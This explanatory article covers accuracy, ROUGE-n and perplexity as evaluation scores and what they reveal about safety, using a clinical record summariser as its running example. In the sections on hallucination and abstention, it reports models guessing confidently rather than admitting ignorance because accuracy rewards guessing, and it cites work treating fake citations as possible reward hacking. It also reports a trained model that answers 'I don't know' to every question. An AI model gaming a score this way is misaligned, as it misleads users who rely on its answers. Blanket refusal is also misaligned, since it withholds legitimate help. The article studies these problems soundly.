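# Accuracy, ROUGE-n and Perplexity: What They Measure in Language Models and What They Can Show About Safety

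## What is a performance score, and what does a safety assessment ask?

Accuracy, ROUGE-n and perplexity are scores that researchers use to describe how well a language model performs. They are quick and cheap to calculate because a person usually doesn't have to read the model's output, and developers report them when comparing models. Someone deciding whether a hospital should use a model needs to know what might go wrong and how bad it would be. How much the scores help with that depends on what each one compares.

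### Language models, benchmarks and references

A language model is a program that takes in text and assigns a probability to every token that could come next. A token is a word or a piece of one. Common words usually have their own token, and the model handles rarer words as several tokens. To generate text, the software picks one token, often by a random draw weighted by the probabilities, adds it to the text, and runs the model again on the result. In *Language Models*, a guide for general readers, Serrano, Brumbaugh and Smith (2023) stress that the probabilities are the model's actual output and the visible words are a processed version of it. They also use this procedure to explain why models "hallucinate", or produce fluent statements that are false or have no support in the source. The model holds facts only as tendencies of some words to follow others. When those tendencies do not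 lead to the right fact, the model produces a plausible wrong one in the same confident prose.

Suppose a hospital wants such a model to condense years of a patient's notes into a paragraph for a doctor. Kahl, Frieden and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluation of electronic health record-integrated artificial intelligence chart review*, collected comments from ten physicians who tried a tool of this kind on recent records at UC San Diego Health. In one record, the notes from a cardiology visit listed the patient's aortic stenosis (a narrowing of the valve through which blood leaves the heart) as severe, but the summary listed it as moderate. That one wrong word would affect a doctor's judgement of the summary and a scoring program's result very differently.

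Before buying the tool, the hospital would probably look at its benchmark results. A benchmark is a fixed set of test items with a rule for scoring a model's outputs. Developers have to keep these items, called the test set, out of the model's training text. Serrano and colleagues compare training on the test set to a student getting the exam paper some weeks early, after which the teacher can't judge from a high mark what the student has learned.

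Some items have a simple scoring rule. *Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns and colleagues, 2025), a review of 445 benchmarks, gives the example of GSM8K, a set of school-level mathematics word problems scored by whether the model's final number matches the right one. A summary has no single right version, because two doctors would condense the same file in different words and both summaries could be good. Developers therefore often score a summary by comparing it with a reference text, a human-written answer or summary that stands in for all the acceptable ones.

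Tests of this kind appeal to a hospital with no evaluation staff. In *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations* (2026), the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) describes them as particularly useful to organisations short of time, expertise or resources, but acknowledges that they cannot meet every aim of an evaluation.

### What each score would register

Accuracy is the share of test items the model answers correctly, as judged against an answer key. ROUGE-n measures how many n-grams, or runs of n consecutive words, an output shares with a reference text. Perplexity reflects how much probability the model gave to each token that came next in an existing text, and a lower value is better.

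To measure the record summariser's accuracy, a developer needs questions with definite answers. The developer might give the model a set of records and ask which drugs the patient is allergic to, or how severe the stenosis is. Accuracy is the share of questions that the model answers correctly. This is useful to know, but answering a question is a different task from deciding unprompted what belongs in a summary. The model could answer "severe" when asked about the valve and still write "moderate" in its summary, or leave the valve out. The questions in common use are often even less like summarising. Asgari, Montaña-Brown and colleagues (2025) observe in *A framework to assess clinical safety and hallucination rates of LLMs* that evaluators of clinical models typically take their questions from licensing exams, which don't test summarising.

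ROUGE-n scores the summary itself. It measures how closely the wording matches a reference written by one doctor, by counting the word sequences they share. If the reference has "severe aortic stenosis" and the summary has "moderate aortic stenosis", the model loses a little credit, about as much as it would for writing "shows" where the doctor wrote "reveals".

Perplexity is even less directly related to what happens on the ward. A developer can compute it by running the model over existing clinical notes, without having the model write a summary, so a wrong word in a summary would not affect the score. A low value means that the model predicts the language of such notes well. In *How Should AI Safety Benchmarks Benchmark Safety?*, a review of 210 safety benchmarks, Yu, Engelmann and colleagues (2026) warn that perplexity measures how well a model fits particular sequences and does not estimate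 how often something bad will happen in use.

The hospital wants task success, meaning that the output does what the user or the setting needed. Here, the doctor who reads the summary should know what matters for treating this patient. All three scores are stand-ins for task success, chosen because a program can compute them more easily than task success itself.

### Risk belongs to a system in use

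Even task success is only part of what a safety assessor wants to know. The EU's AI Act, whose definitions appear on the European Commission's *Article 3* page, defines performance and risk separately. Performance is "the ability of an AI system to achieve its intended purpose", while risk combines the probability of harm with its severity. Deployment risk similarly combines the likelihood and severity of harms from a system in use.

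The "system" in that definition includes more than the model. The tool that Kahl and colleagues studied consisted of a model (the original GPT-4, released by OpenAI in March 2023), a fixed prompt, software that let doctors pick notes from a list, and a cap of 8,192 tokens on what the model could read and write for one summary. Long records ran into the cap, and one physician complained that it had restricted the summary to two notes. A more capable model with the same cap would have missed the same material, and scores computed on short test documents would not have revealed the problem.

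People are part of the system too. The main safeguard at UC San Diego was the physician, who had to check the summary and would be liable for acting on a mistake. How well that works depends on the kind of mistake. A doctor who partly remembers the cardiology visit may question the word "moderate". But nothing in the summary prompts a doctor to look for a finding it leaves out, and Kahl and colleagues judge missing information to be harder to detect than invented information. The AI Act also uses the term "reasonably foreseeable misuse" for use outside the instructions that a provider should anticipate. If the instructions call for checking, a busy doctor who reads the summary and skips the notes seems to be an example.

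A performance score measures how well a model does on average over a set of items. A safety assessor asks what harm the system could do, how often, and to whom. The same data can look quite different for these two purposes. Asgari and colleagues had doctors check 12,999 sentences in 450 consultation notes, which GPT-4 had written from transcripts, and mark every sentence that the transcript did not support. The doctors marked 191 sentences, or 1.47%, so about 98.5% passed, which would be an excellent result on most tests. But 84 of the unsupported sentences were "major", meaning that they could have changed the patient's diagnosis or treatment if nobody corrected them. Because the notes averaged about 29 sentences each, that is roughly one major unsupported sentence for every five notes.

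The figure needs some care because it pools 18 experiments with different prompts and procedures. Some went badly, while the two best produced only one and two major hallucinations in 25 notes. All the researchers worked for Tortus, a company that sells such software. Newer models may well do better, but with any model, a small error rate per sentence becomes a much larger error rate per patient.

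An average score also doesn't show which patients the errors affect. One physician in the San Diego trial noticed that a summary had left out a patient's premenstrual dysphoric disorder, a severe form of premenstrual syndrome, although doctors had changed her medication because of it. The physician wondered whether the model tended to omit symptoms that affect women. One case can't show whether it does, but if it does, the average could be high even though women consistently receive worse summaries.

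### Four steps from a score to a conclusion about risk

The hospital's managers can conclude from a good score that the summariser is safe enough to use only if the score measures the right thing, the sample can reveal rare failures, the test resembles actual use, and someone weighs the failures by the harm they do.

Validity is the degree to which a score supports the conclusion someone draws from it. Bean and colleagues describe a benchmark as a task and a scoring rule that together represent some phenomenon, and either can fail to represent it. For the summariser, the phenomenon might be whether it gives the doctor a true and sufficient picture of the patient. The task might be to summarise a hundred files, and the rule might be word overlap with a reference. That rule fails to represent the phenomenon if a summary can overlap heavily with the reference and still be false, as the valve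 example suggests it can. Only 53.4% of the articles in the review offered any evidence that their benchmark measured what it was meant to measure. Yu and colleagues add that safety tests tend to use a series of stand-ins. An idea such as harm is turned into a set of prompts, the prompts into outputs, and the outputs into a number, and some meaning is lost at each step.

A valid score can still come from too few cases to reveal a rare fault. Suppose the summariser invents a drug allergy in one note out of every thousand. A test on 25 notes, the number that Asgari and colleagues used for each experiment, would miss this fault more than 97 times out of 100. A hospital that produces a thousand summaries a day would get about one such error a day. The score alone doesn't show this risk, and Bean and colleagues found that only 16% of the benchmarks they reviewed came with uncertainty estimates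 or statistical tests to compare results.

Test conditions can also differ from clinical practice. Most of the experiments by Asgari and colleagues used transcripts from PriMock, a public collection of mock consultations, whereas the San Diego physicians worked with real files, whose length and repetition exposed the problem with the token cap. Fewer than 10% of the benchmarks that Bean and colleagues reviewed used complete real-world tasks. In medical summarising, only two of 30 studies in a review by Bednarczyk and colleagues, cited in the reporting checklist *MEDAI-LLM-SUMM*, tested the model on data from institutions or populations not involved in its development.

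Only one of those 30 studies analysed the risk to patients from the model's errors. An unweighted score counts a wrong valve grade and a wrong shoe size equally. To weigh errors by risk, Asgari and colleagues borrowed a method from medical device certification. They rated each kind of error for likelihood, from very low to very high, and for consequence, from a minor injury or inconvenience to one person up to the deaths of several, then combined the two ratings to determine the risk. In *Quality of Clinical Notes Created by Ambient Listening Generative AI*, a pilot study of software that drafts notes from consulting-room conversations, physicians rated each error from 0 to 5 by the harm it might cause if left uncorrected.

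*Beyond Accuracy* (2026) proposes instead scoring medical answers for language that could plausibly lead to harm if a patient acted on it, such as instructions about treatment or cues about urgency. Evaluators then don't need experts to label answers as correct or incorrect, a task on which doctors often disagree. The method suits a chatbot that gives advice better than it suits the record summariser, where "moderate aortic stenosis" contains no instruction and is dangerous because it is untrue.

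Weighing errors by severity can also change which problem looks worst. Asgari and colleagues found that 44% of hallucinations were major, compared with 16.7% of omissions, and concluded that hallucinations are more likely to harm patients. This is true per error, but doctors marked 1,712 omissions, of which 286 were major, more than three times the number of major hallucinations. A hospital that worked only on preventing hallucinations would leave most of these major errors unaddressed.

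## What does accuracy count, and which errors does it hide?

Suppose the developer of the hospital's record summariser asks the model 1,000 questions about patients' records, and its answers match the answer key on 990. Its accuracy, the share of questions answered correctly, is 99%.

Another thousand questions would probably have given a slightly different figure. The standard error describes the typical size of this chance variation. For an accuracy a measured on n items, it is

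√(a(1 − a)/n)

which here comes to √(0.99 × 0.01/1,000) = 0.0031, or about 0.3 percentage points. Statisticians usually allow about two standard errors on each side, which gives a range of 98.4% to 99.6%. That looks narrow, but it means that the model gets somewhere between 4 and 16 questions in a thousand wrong, and a hospital would care a good deal about the difference. If a rival model got 985 of another thousand questions right, the half-point gap between the two would be no larger than its own standard error, and the developer could not tell which model was better.

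The formula assumes that the test questions are drawn independently from those that will come up in use. Twenty questions about the same confusing file tend to be answered right or wrong together, so a test built that way is less precise than the formula suggests. The formula also accounts only for sampling error, not for mistakes in the marking, and it gives the same result whichever ten answers were wrong. An updated model could fail on ten different questions and still have an accuracy of 99%.

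### How a program marks an answer

To calculate accuracy, developers must mark the text a model produces for each item as correct or incorrect. They can do this in several ways, and the choice can change the score by far more than the standard error.

The scoring method that takes the least computation doesn't require the model to write an answer. The prompt shows a question with options A to D, and the software checks which of the four letters the model rates as the most probable next token. *Abstention Is Not Threshold Compliance* (2026), a study of open models (those whose weights anyone can download), marks four-option questions this way. It repeats each question with the options rotated and averages the results, because the order can affect which option a model picks. In another version, called cloze, the prompt contains only the question, and the software calculates how probable the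 text of each option would be as a continuation.

If the model writes an answer, a program can score it by exact match, which checks whether the answer is identical to the reference text. This works for a surname or a year, but it marks "3/2" as wrong if the reference text is "1.5".

Many models also write out their reasoning, so the scoring program first has to find the final answer in a longer text. *Thinking in a Low-Resource Language* (2026) describes a program that failed at this. The prompts told the model to write "The answer is" and a letter on a new line, but the program ignored that line and took the last option mentioned anywhere in the response. If a model gave the right letter and then explained why the other options were wrong, the program scored the last option in the explanation instead. This lowered the scores of wordy models but not terse ones. In one comparison, it created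 a false gain of 29.8 percentage points for a fine-tuned model (one with extra training on chosen material). The researchers believed the result and wrote it up before they found the fault.

The remaining method is a judge model, a language model that grades another model's outputs. A judge can recognise a correct answer in unfamiliar wording, but it can also make mistakes. *Answer Matching Outperforms Multiple Choice for Language Model Evaluation* (Chandak, Goel and colleagues, 2025) compared two kinds of judge. One kind decided whether an answer was correct without seeing a reference answer. The other decided only whether the answer matched a reference answer, a method the paper calls answer matching.

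In one experiment, they tested Qwen2.5-7B, a small open model, on the hardest problems in MATH, a set of competition problems whose answers a rule-based program can check reliably. They recorded which problems the model could solve without seeing answer options, then compared each marking method's results with that record, problem by problem. They measured agreement with Scott's π, which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for agreement no better than chance.

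| Marking method | Agreement (Scott's π) |
|---|---|
| Probability of each option's text (cloze) | 0.07 |
| Multiple choice with all options shown | 0.26 |
| Model judges each option true or false separately | 0.43 |
| Judge model without a reference answer (DeepSeek v3) | 0.72 |
| Answer matching by a very small model (Qwen3, 1.7 billion parameters) | 0.97 |
| Answer matching by DeepSeek v3 | 0.98 |

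Ordinary multiple choice did badly mostly because it overestimated the model's ability. In 85% of the disagreements, the model picked the right option for a problem it could not solve unaided. The true-or-false method put the model's accuracy at about 50%, close to the 52% from answer matching, although the two methods often disagreed about individual problems. An accuracy figure can therefore be about right even when many of the individual marks are wrong.

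A model can pick the right option without solving the problem, partly because the wrong options often look wrong. Chandak and colleagues trained a small model, Qwen3-4B, to choose among the options without the question. It got 39% right on MMLU, a popular set of four-option exam questions, compared with 25% for blind guessing. On MMLU-Pro, a version with ten options, it got 41%, compared with 10% for guessing. GPT-4 Turbo wrote the extra wrong options in MMLU-Pro, which seems to have made the right one easier to spot. These results show how much of a test a model could pass without the questions, but not that ordinary models pass it that way. Without the special training, the same Qwen model got only 23% on MMLU-Pro.

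Removing the answer options also changed which models looked best. On GPQA-Diamond, a set of graduate-level questions, scores dropped by over 20%, and several open models fell in the rankings while some of OpenAI's rose. Someone who used the multiple-choice results to choose a model for writing free text could have picked the wrong one.

Answer matching has its own limitations. Chandak and colleagues had to discard more than half of the questions because, without the options, these were too vague or had several right answers. The remaining questions leaned towards science and engineering. They did not test whether a model could fool the matcher, for example by listing several answers at once. The method also does not suit summaries, which have no single right version. A developer grading summaries with a judge model may have to do without a reference. When Chandak and colleagues compared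 judges without a reference to human graders, more than 80% of the strongest judges' mistakes were wrong answers marked as correct.

The answer key can be wrong too. Suppose the key for the developer's 1,000 questions has five wrong answers. A model that read every record perfectly would score 99.5%. If a model scores 99%, as many as five of its ten marked errors could be right answers, in which case its real error rate is half of what the score implies. Five wrong entries matter much less for a model that scores 60%. A score above 99.5% may even be a bad sign, because the model has to match some of the key's mistakes to get it, which is most likely to happen if the test has leaked into its training text.

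### Why a guess beats "I don't know"

The wording of the prompt can also change the score. In *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2026) tested several models on SimpleQA, a benchmark of 4,326 short factual questions. Claude Opus 4.5 got 37% right. When the researchers added a line telling it to always answer, and to guess if unsure, it got 46%. The extra line contained no facts, so the model presumably did better because it guessed instead of admitting that it didn't know. Gemini 3 Pro got 71% with or without the line.

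Accuracy gives zero points for both a wrong answer and an abstention. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) explained in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, an earlier version of the same work, why this rewards guessing. If the model's best guess has probability p of being right, guessing earns p points on average, while "I don't know" always earns zero. Guessing therefore has the higher expected score whenever p is above zero. For example, a random guess at a stranger's birthday has a 1 in 365 chance of earning the point.

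The researchers prove this whatever the model believes about the answer, as long as the marks are only 1 or 0 and every abstention gets 0. Most tests meet those conditions. The researchers examined ten prominent benchmarks, and nine gave no credit for "I don't know". The tenth, WildBench, has a ten-point scale on which "I don't know" might get 3 or 4 and a fair answer with factual errors might get 5 or 6.

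Kalai and colleagues, three of whom are current or former OpenAI employees, argue that this marking helps explain why models still hallucinate. Developers choose training data, methods and finished models partly by their scores. Teaching a model to admit ignorance may lower its accuracy, which would make the change look like a step backwards.

OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate* (2025), a web article published with the preprint, compares two of the company's small models on SimpleQA. The Nature article reruns this comparison, once with the plain questions and once with the instruction to guess.

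| Model and prompt | Right | Wrong | No answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| **OpenAI's published figures** | | | |
| GPT-5-thinking-mini | 22% | 26% | 52% |
| o4-mini | 24% | 75% | 1% |
| **New run, plain questions** | | | |
| GPT-5-mini | 16.0% | 20.8% | 63.2% |
| o4-mini | 20.6% | 76.8% | 2.6% |
| **New run, told to guess** | | | |
| GPT-5-mini | 21.8% | 76.7% | 1.5% |
| o4-mini | 20.2% | 79.3% | 0.4% |

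In the published figures, o4-mini scores two points higher on accuracy than GPT-5-thinking-mini but gives nearly three times as many wrong answers. When GPT-5-thinking-mini does answer, it is right 46% of the time, compared with 24% for o4-mini. Someone comparing the two on accuracy alone would choose o4-mini, which is much more likely to mislead a user.

In the new run, the researchers told GPT-5-mini to guess, and the share of test questions it answered rose by about 62 percentage points. Right answers rose by 5.8 points and wrong answers by 55.9, or roughly one extra right answer for every ten extra wrong ones. The model had mostly been declining questions that it would have got wrong. This was good judgement, but it put the model behind o4-mini when the two were compared by accuracy alone.

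### What a wrong answer should cost

Some human exams discourage guessing by taking marks away for errors. Suppose a right answer earns 1 point, an abstention 0, and a wrong answer loses L points. A model whose best guess is right with probability p then earns p − (1 − p)L on average by answering. To make answering worthwhile only above some confidence threshold t, the examiner can set L = t/(1 − t). Answering pays when

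p − (1 − p) × t/(1 − t) > 0.

Multiplying both sides by 1 − t gives p(1 − t) − (1 − p)t > 0. The pt terms cancel, leaving p > t. The penalty is 1 point for a threshold of 50%, 3 points for 75% (misprinted as 2 in the preprint), and 9 points for 90%. With a threshold of zero there is no penalty, so the score is ordinary accuracy.

A hospital could choose the threshold by comparing the consequences of a wrong answer with those of no answer. If the model gives no answer about a patient's allergies, a doctor spends a few minutes looking through the notes, but if it names the wrong drug, the patient may receive one that harms them. A threshold of 90% or higher seems reasonable for allergies, while 50% might do for finding the name of a referring clinic.

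Even a mild penalty of 1 point per error reverses the accuracy ranking of the two OpenAI models. Based on the published figures, GPT-5-thinking-mini scores 22 − 26 = −4 points per hundred questions and o4-mini scores 24 − 75 = −51. Both scores are below the 0 that a model would get for answering nothing.

Kalai and colleagues tested how the choice of score might affect a developer's decision about a simple safeguard against hallucination. With the safeguard, a model answers twice, compares the two answers, and abstains if they conflict. This reduced errors in Gemini 3 Pro, GPT-5, Grok 4 and Claude Opus 4.5, but it also lowered their accuracy by 3 to 13 points, so a developer who went by accuracy would leave it out. When the researchers rescored the same answers and subtracted 1 point for each error, the safeguard raised the scores by 7 to 23 points.

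They also propose stating the scoring rule in the prompt, as an exam paper does, so that a model can abstain when errors carry a large penalty and guess when they carry none. The models generally abstained more often as the stated threshold rose, but not nearly often enough. With penalties of 3 and 9 points, all four scored below zero without the safeguard.

*Are LLM Decisions Faithful to Verbal Confidence?* (2026) found models responding even less to a stated penalty. They kept answering as the penalty rose, and their average scores fell below zero, particularly on difficult tests. Adding an instruction to use their confidence to avoid the penalty made almost no difference.

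Models do have some information about their own reliability. *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior* (2026) estimated GPT-4o's confidence from the probabilities it gave to its answers. The model's error rate fell steadily as this confidence rose (correlation −0.97), and it was equally likely to answer or abstain at about 77% confidence. *The Commit-Abstain Circuit* (Nguyen, Xu and colleagues, 2026) found that ten small open models had internal signs that a question was unanswerable but often answered anyway. Perhaps models acquire a confidence threshold for answering in training and don't change it much when a prompt asks for a different one. If so, a hospital can't make a model cautious just by telling it how serious errors would be.

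It is also hard to tell how much of the guessing comes from the scoring. *Are Fake Citations a Form of Reward Hacking?* (2026) points out that the 2025 preprint names both missing knowledge and the reward for guessing as causes, but that it has no experiment separating the two.

*Rewarding Intellectual Humility* (Jha, Mahajan and colleagues, 2026) provides some evidence that rewards matter, at least during training. The researchers trained Qwen-3-4B on multiple-choice questions from medical entrance exams, giving it 1 point for a right answer, −1 for a wrong one and 0.3 for "I don't know". Wrong answers fell from 32.5% to 10.3%, but right answers also fell, from 67.5% to 48.0%.

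Whether the trained model is better depends on how heavily errors are penalized. With a penalty of 1 point per error and no credit for abstaining, it scores 37.7 points per hundred questions and the original scores 35.0. This is effectively a tie, because the test had only about 100 questions and the standard error on each percentage is about 5 points. With a penalty of 3 points, the trained model scores about 17 and the original scores −30. Rewarding abstention can also go too far. Granite-3.3-2B, a smaller model that the team trained with the same 0.3 points for abstaining, ended up answering "I don't know" to every question, which eliminated its errors but made it useless.

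Even with a penalty for errors, all errors are scored as equally bad. Kalai and colleagues acknowledge this and note that an invented acronym matters less than an invented weight limit for a lift. They also concede that people rarely state a confidence threshold when they ask a question, so a test that includes one is less like ordinary use.

### When the cases that matter are rare

Accuracy can also be misleading when a program has to find a few items among many. Suppose a filter reads every prompt sent to a chatbot and flags the harmful ones, and 1 prompt in 10,000 is harmful. Statisticians call this proportion the base rate.

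If a filter passes all of a million prompts, 100 of which are harmful, it is right about the 999,900 harmless ones and wrong about the 100 harmful ones, so its accuracy is 99.99%. A better filter might flag 99% of harmful prompts (its sensitivity) and pass 99% of harmless ones (its specificity). The two filters compare as follows.

| | Passes everything | 99% sensitivity and specificity |
|---|---|---|
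| Harmful prompts caught | 0 of 100 | 99 of 100 |
| Harmless prompts flagged | 0 | 9,999 |
| Accuracy | 99.99% | 99.00% |
| Recall | 0% | 99% |
| Precision | undefined | 0.98% |
| F1 | 0% | 1.9% |

The useless filter has the higher accuracy. The reason is that accuracy is an average of sensitivity and specificity, weighted by how common each kind of prompt is:

accuracy = base rate × sensitivity + (1 − base rate) × specificity.

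With a base rate of 0.0001, sensitivity has almost no effect on accuracy. The second filter makes 99 more correct decisions on harmful prompts and 9,999 fewer on harmless ones, and accuracy gives each decision the same weight.

Precision and recall describe the two kinds of mistake separately. Recall, also called sensitivity, is the share of items in the category that the filter flags. Precision is the share of flagged items that belong to the category. The second filter flags 10,098 items, of which 99 belong to the category, so its precision is just under 1%. The first filter flags nothing, so its precision is undefined.

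F1 combines precision P and recall R into one number, their harmonic mean:

F1 = 2PR/(P + R).

F1 is a harmonic mean, so it stays close to the smaller of precision and recall. A filter therefore can't get a high F1 by flagging everything or by flagging only the one prompt it rates most likely to be harmful. F1 also leaves out the harmless prompts that the filter correctly passes, which gave the first filter its high accuracy. But F1 weights precision and recall equally, which may not suit the use. The second filter, for example, has an F1 of only 1.9%, although it stops nearly all the harmful prompts.

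Whether a precision of 1% is acceptable depends on what happens after an alarm. If the prompt goes to a slower and more careful check, the filter has reduced the prompts to check from a million to about ten thousand and missed only one harmful one. If the user's account is suspended, roughly a hundred users who did nothing wrong lose access for each one who sent a harmful prompt. To make half of the alarms true, the developer would need to raise specificity from 99% to about 99.99%. Raising sensitivity to 100% would add only one true alarm.

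Accuracy and precision also depend on the mix of prompts in the test. On a benchmark with equal numbers of harmful and harmless prompts, the second filter's accuracy and precision would both be 99%, but a company that expected the same precision in real use would get only about one true alarm in every hundred. Sensitivity and specificity apply better to real use, provided that the harmful and harmless test prompts each resemble the real ones, and the company can combine them with its own base rate to calculate precision.

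### Where accuracy is the right measure

Suppose the hospital wants a model to sort incoming letters by department. Each letter belongs to one department, the model must send every letter somewhere, and a misdirected letter causes about the same delay wherever it ends up. If the test letters are a fair sample of the incoming mail and someone has checked the answer key and the scoring program, accuracy estimates the share of letters that will go to the right department. The hospital wants to know that share, so a more elaborate score would add little.

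Accuracy alone may not be enough if the job changes slightly. If one letter in 500 is an urgent cancer referral, the hospital also needs the recall on those letters, because a model could miss all of them and lose only 0.2 percentage points of accuracy. If a clerk can deal with unclear letters, the model should be able to pass them on, and the developer should count those separately from mistakes. High accuracy may also not be good news, even when it fairly measures what a model knows, as on a test of knowledge useful for making weapons.

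For the record summariser, the developer could report how many questions the model answered correctly, answered wrongly and declined, and attach the wrong answers. If there were ten errors in a thousand questions, a doctor could read them all in a few minutes.

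## How is a ROUGE score computed, and what does it depend on?

A ROUGE-n score is based on how many n-grams a summary shares with a reference text, which is easy to count by hand for a sentence or two. A published score also depends on the software, its settings and who wrote the reference.

### A substitute for 3,000 hours of reading

Chin-Yew Lin of the University of Southern California introduced the score in *ROUGE* (2004). Researchers at the time compared their summarising programs at the Document Understanding Conference (DUC), a yearly evaluation sponsored by NIST. Lin estimated that even simple human ratings on that scale would take over 3,000 hours, too long for researchers to test their programs often. ROUGE stands for Recall-Oriented Understudy for Gisting Evaluation, with "understudy" meaning that the score stands in for a human judge.

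To see whether it could, Lin compared ROUGE with the ratings from three years of DUC. The judges had marked how much of each piece of a human summary the program's summary also expressed, and the average of these marks was the coverage score. Lin calculated the correlation between the programs' average coverage and their average ROUGE scores. A correlation of 1 means that the two rise together in a straight line, and 0 means that they have no linear relation. The table gives his results for one reference text per summary, with the words left unchanged.

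| Task | Programs | Summaries rated per program | ROUGE-1 | ROUGE-2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One article, 100 words (2001) | 12 | 149 | 0.76 | 0.84 |
| One article, 100 words (2002) | 14 | 295 | 0.98 | 0.99 |
| One article, 10 words (2003) | 14 | 624 | 0.96 | 0.75 |
| Set of articles, 100 words (2001) | 14 | 29 | 0.48 | 0.55 |
| Set of articles, 100 words (2002) | 10 | 59 | 0.66 | 0.83 |
| Set of articles, 100 words (2003) | 18 | 30 | 0.58 | 0.69 |

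The correlations were high for single articles and much lower for sets of articles. Lin thought the small number of rated summaries might explain the difference. With 14 programs, a correlation has to exceed about 0.53 to pass the usual statistical test, so the 0.48 from 2001 could be due to chance. The ratings were also somewhat inconsistent. *Looking for a Few Good Metrics*, a companion paper from the same year, reports that judges who rated the same pair of texts more than once agreed with themselves about 82% of the time for single articles and 92% for sets.

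These correlations are based on averages over whole programs, and the judges were rating coverage. They don't show whether ROUGE tracks the quality or truth of a summary.

### The formula

ROUGE-n starts by listing every n-gram in the reference text and every n-gram in the output. A text of w words has w − n + 1 of them, so a seven-word sentence has seven single words and six bigrams. For each n-gram g, the program then takes the smaller of its two counts and adds these up to get the number of matches:

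matches = Σ min(count of g in output, count of g in reference)

Taking the smaller count is called clipping. *BLEU* (Papineni, Roukos and colleagues, 2002), a paper on scoring machine translation, shows why it is needed with a translation that consists of the word "the" seven times and the reference "The cat is on the mat". Without clipping, all seven words would count as matches because "the" occurs in the reference. Clipping allows only two matches, since "the" occurs there twice.

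Recall and precision divide the matches by different totals:

recall = matches / n-grams in the reference

precision = matches / n-grams in the output

F1 is their harmonic mean, as it is for a filter, and here it simplifies to

F1 = 2 × matches / (n-grams in the reference + n-grams in the output).

Lin defined ROUGE-n as recall alone. That worked at DUC because the organisers limited the length of the summaries. Without a limit, a program can raise its recall by writing more, since extra words can add matches but never remove any. A summariser that copied out a patient's whole file would have a recall close to 1. Most researchers now report F1, which combines recall with precision, so extra words that match nothing lower the score.

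Length can still affect ROUGE scores. *STRUCTSURVEY* (2026) compared two systems that write survey papers. The new system wrote longer surveys and had a higher ROUGE-1 recall (0.448 against 0.419) with about the same precision. Across the surveys, the extra length had a rank correlation of 0.67 with the gain in ROUGE-1 F1 and 0.39 with the gain in ROUGE-2 F1. Length therefore seems to account for part of the gain, more so for single words than for bigrams.

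ROUGE-L, another common variant, uses the longest series of words that occur in both texts in the same order, with gaps allowed, instead of n-grams of a fixed size. It divides the length of this series by the length of each text to get recall and precision. In Lin's example, the reference is "police killed the gunman". The outputs "police kill the gunman" and "the gunman kill police" each share one bigram with it, so they get the same ROUGE-2 score. ROUGE-L gives the first 0.75 and the second 0.5.

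BLEU, the translation score of Papineni and colleagues, is based on precision. It averages the shares of the output's words, bigrams, trigrams and four-word sequences that occur in a reference. Because a very short output could have high precision, BLEU also applies a penalty when the outputs are shorter than the references.

### A worked example

Suppose a doctor's reference summary contains the sentence "the patient is not allergic to penicillin". One model writes "the patient is allergic to penicillin", which is false. Another writes "no known penicillin allergy", which is correct.

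All six words of the false output occur in the seven-word reference, so ROUGE-1 recall is 6/7, precision is 6/6, and F1 is 2 × 6/(7 + 6) = 0.92. For ROUGE-2, the reference has six bigrams and the output has five. They share four: "the patient", "patient is", "allergic to" and "to penicillin". Omitting "not" removes two of the reference's bigrams ("is not" and "not allergic") and creates one that the reference lacks ("is allergic"). F1 is 2 × 4/(6 + 5) = 0.73.

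The correct output has four words and shares only "penicillin" with the reference, so its F1 is 2 × 1/(7 + 4) = 0.18. It shares no bigrams.

| Output and score | Matches | Recall | Precision | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **"the patient is allergic to penicillin"** | | | | |
| ROUGE-1 | 6 | 0.86 | 1.00 | 0.92 |
| ROUGE-2 | 4 | 0.67 | 0.80 | 0.73 |
| **"no known penicillin allergy"** | | | | |
| ROUGE-1 | 1 | 0.14 | 0.25 | 0.18 |
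| ROUGE-2 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

For each output, ROUGE-L gives the same F1 as ROUGE-1. All six words of the false sentence occur in the reference in the same order, and the correct sentence shares only one word with the reference.

A second reference would change the score. Suppose another doctor had summarised the same record as "no known penicillin allergy". The correct output matches this reference perfectly, but its score depends on how the scoring software combines the two references. Lin describes three ways. Pooling the references gives a ROUGE-1 recall of (1 + 4)/(7 + 4) = 0.45. Keeping only the best match gives 1. Lin's own software leaves out each reference in turn, takes the best match among the rest, and averages the results, which with two references gives (0.14 + 1)/2 = 0.57. Lin chose this procedure so that he could score the human summaries against each other and compare them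 fairly with the summaries written by programs.

### How settings and software change the score

Programs that calculate ROUGE have several optional settings. One is stemming, which cuts off word endings so that "kill" and "killed" count as the same word. Stemming would not help the correct output above, because the usual Porter stemmer turns "allergic" into "allerg" but "allergy" into "allergi". Another setting removes stopwords, very common words such as "the" and "to". Lin found that this usually improved the correlation with human ratings, and for the 2001 sets of articles it raised ROUGE-1's correlation from 0.48 to 0.86. But if the list of stopwords includes "not", both the reference and the false output become "patient allergic penicillin", and the false output scores a perfect 1.

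In *Rogue Scores*, Grusky (2023) measured how much such choices affect the score by scoring one set of summaries with Lin's original software and changing one setting at a time. The summaries came from Lead-3, a baseline that copies the first three sentences of a news article. The references were the bullet-point highlights that CNN and the Daily Mail published with their articles. The table gives the change in score for each setting, in points on a scale from 0 to 100.

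| Change | ROUGE-1 | ROUGE-2 | ROUGE-L |
|---|---|---|---|
| Turn stemming on | +1.68 | +0.54 | +1.31 |
| Give recall instead of F1 | +10.88 | +5.00 | +9.92 |
| Leave out stopwords | −2.21 | −0.58 | −0.99 |
| Ignore where sentences end | none | none | −11.17 |
| *Average gap between the top five models* | *0.50* | *0.18* | *0.53* |

Stemming alone raises ROUGE-1 by more than three times the average gap between the best models. For example, PEGASUS and BART, two models from 2020, have nearly identical published ROUGE-1 scores of 44.17 and 44.16. According to Grusky, however, the PEGASUS team used stemming and the BART team apparently did not. If stemming helped BART as much as it helped Lead-3, BART would be well over a point ahead.

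Readers can correct for such differences only if papers report them. Grusky reviewed 2,834 papers with ROUGE scores, published over two decades at major machine learning and language conferences, and found that only 5% listed their settings. He counted 20% as reproducible, meaning that they named both software and settings, named software that has no settings, or released complete scoring code. He compares this with a project that reproduced 39% of a sample of psychology studies, but the two figures aren't really comparable, because the psychologists repeated the experiments, while Grusky checked only whether a paper gave enough information to repeat the scoring.

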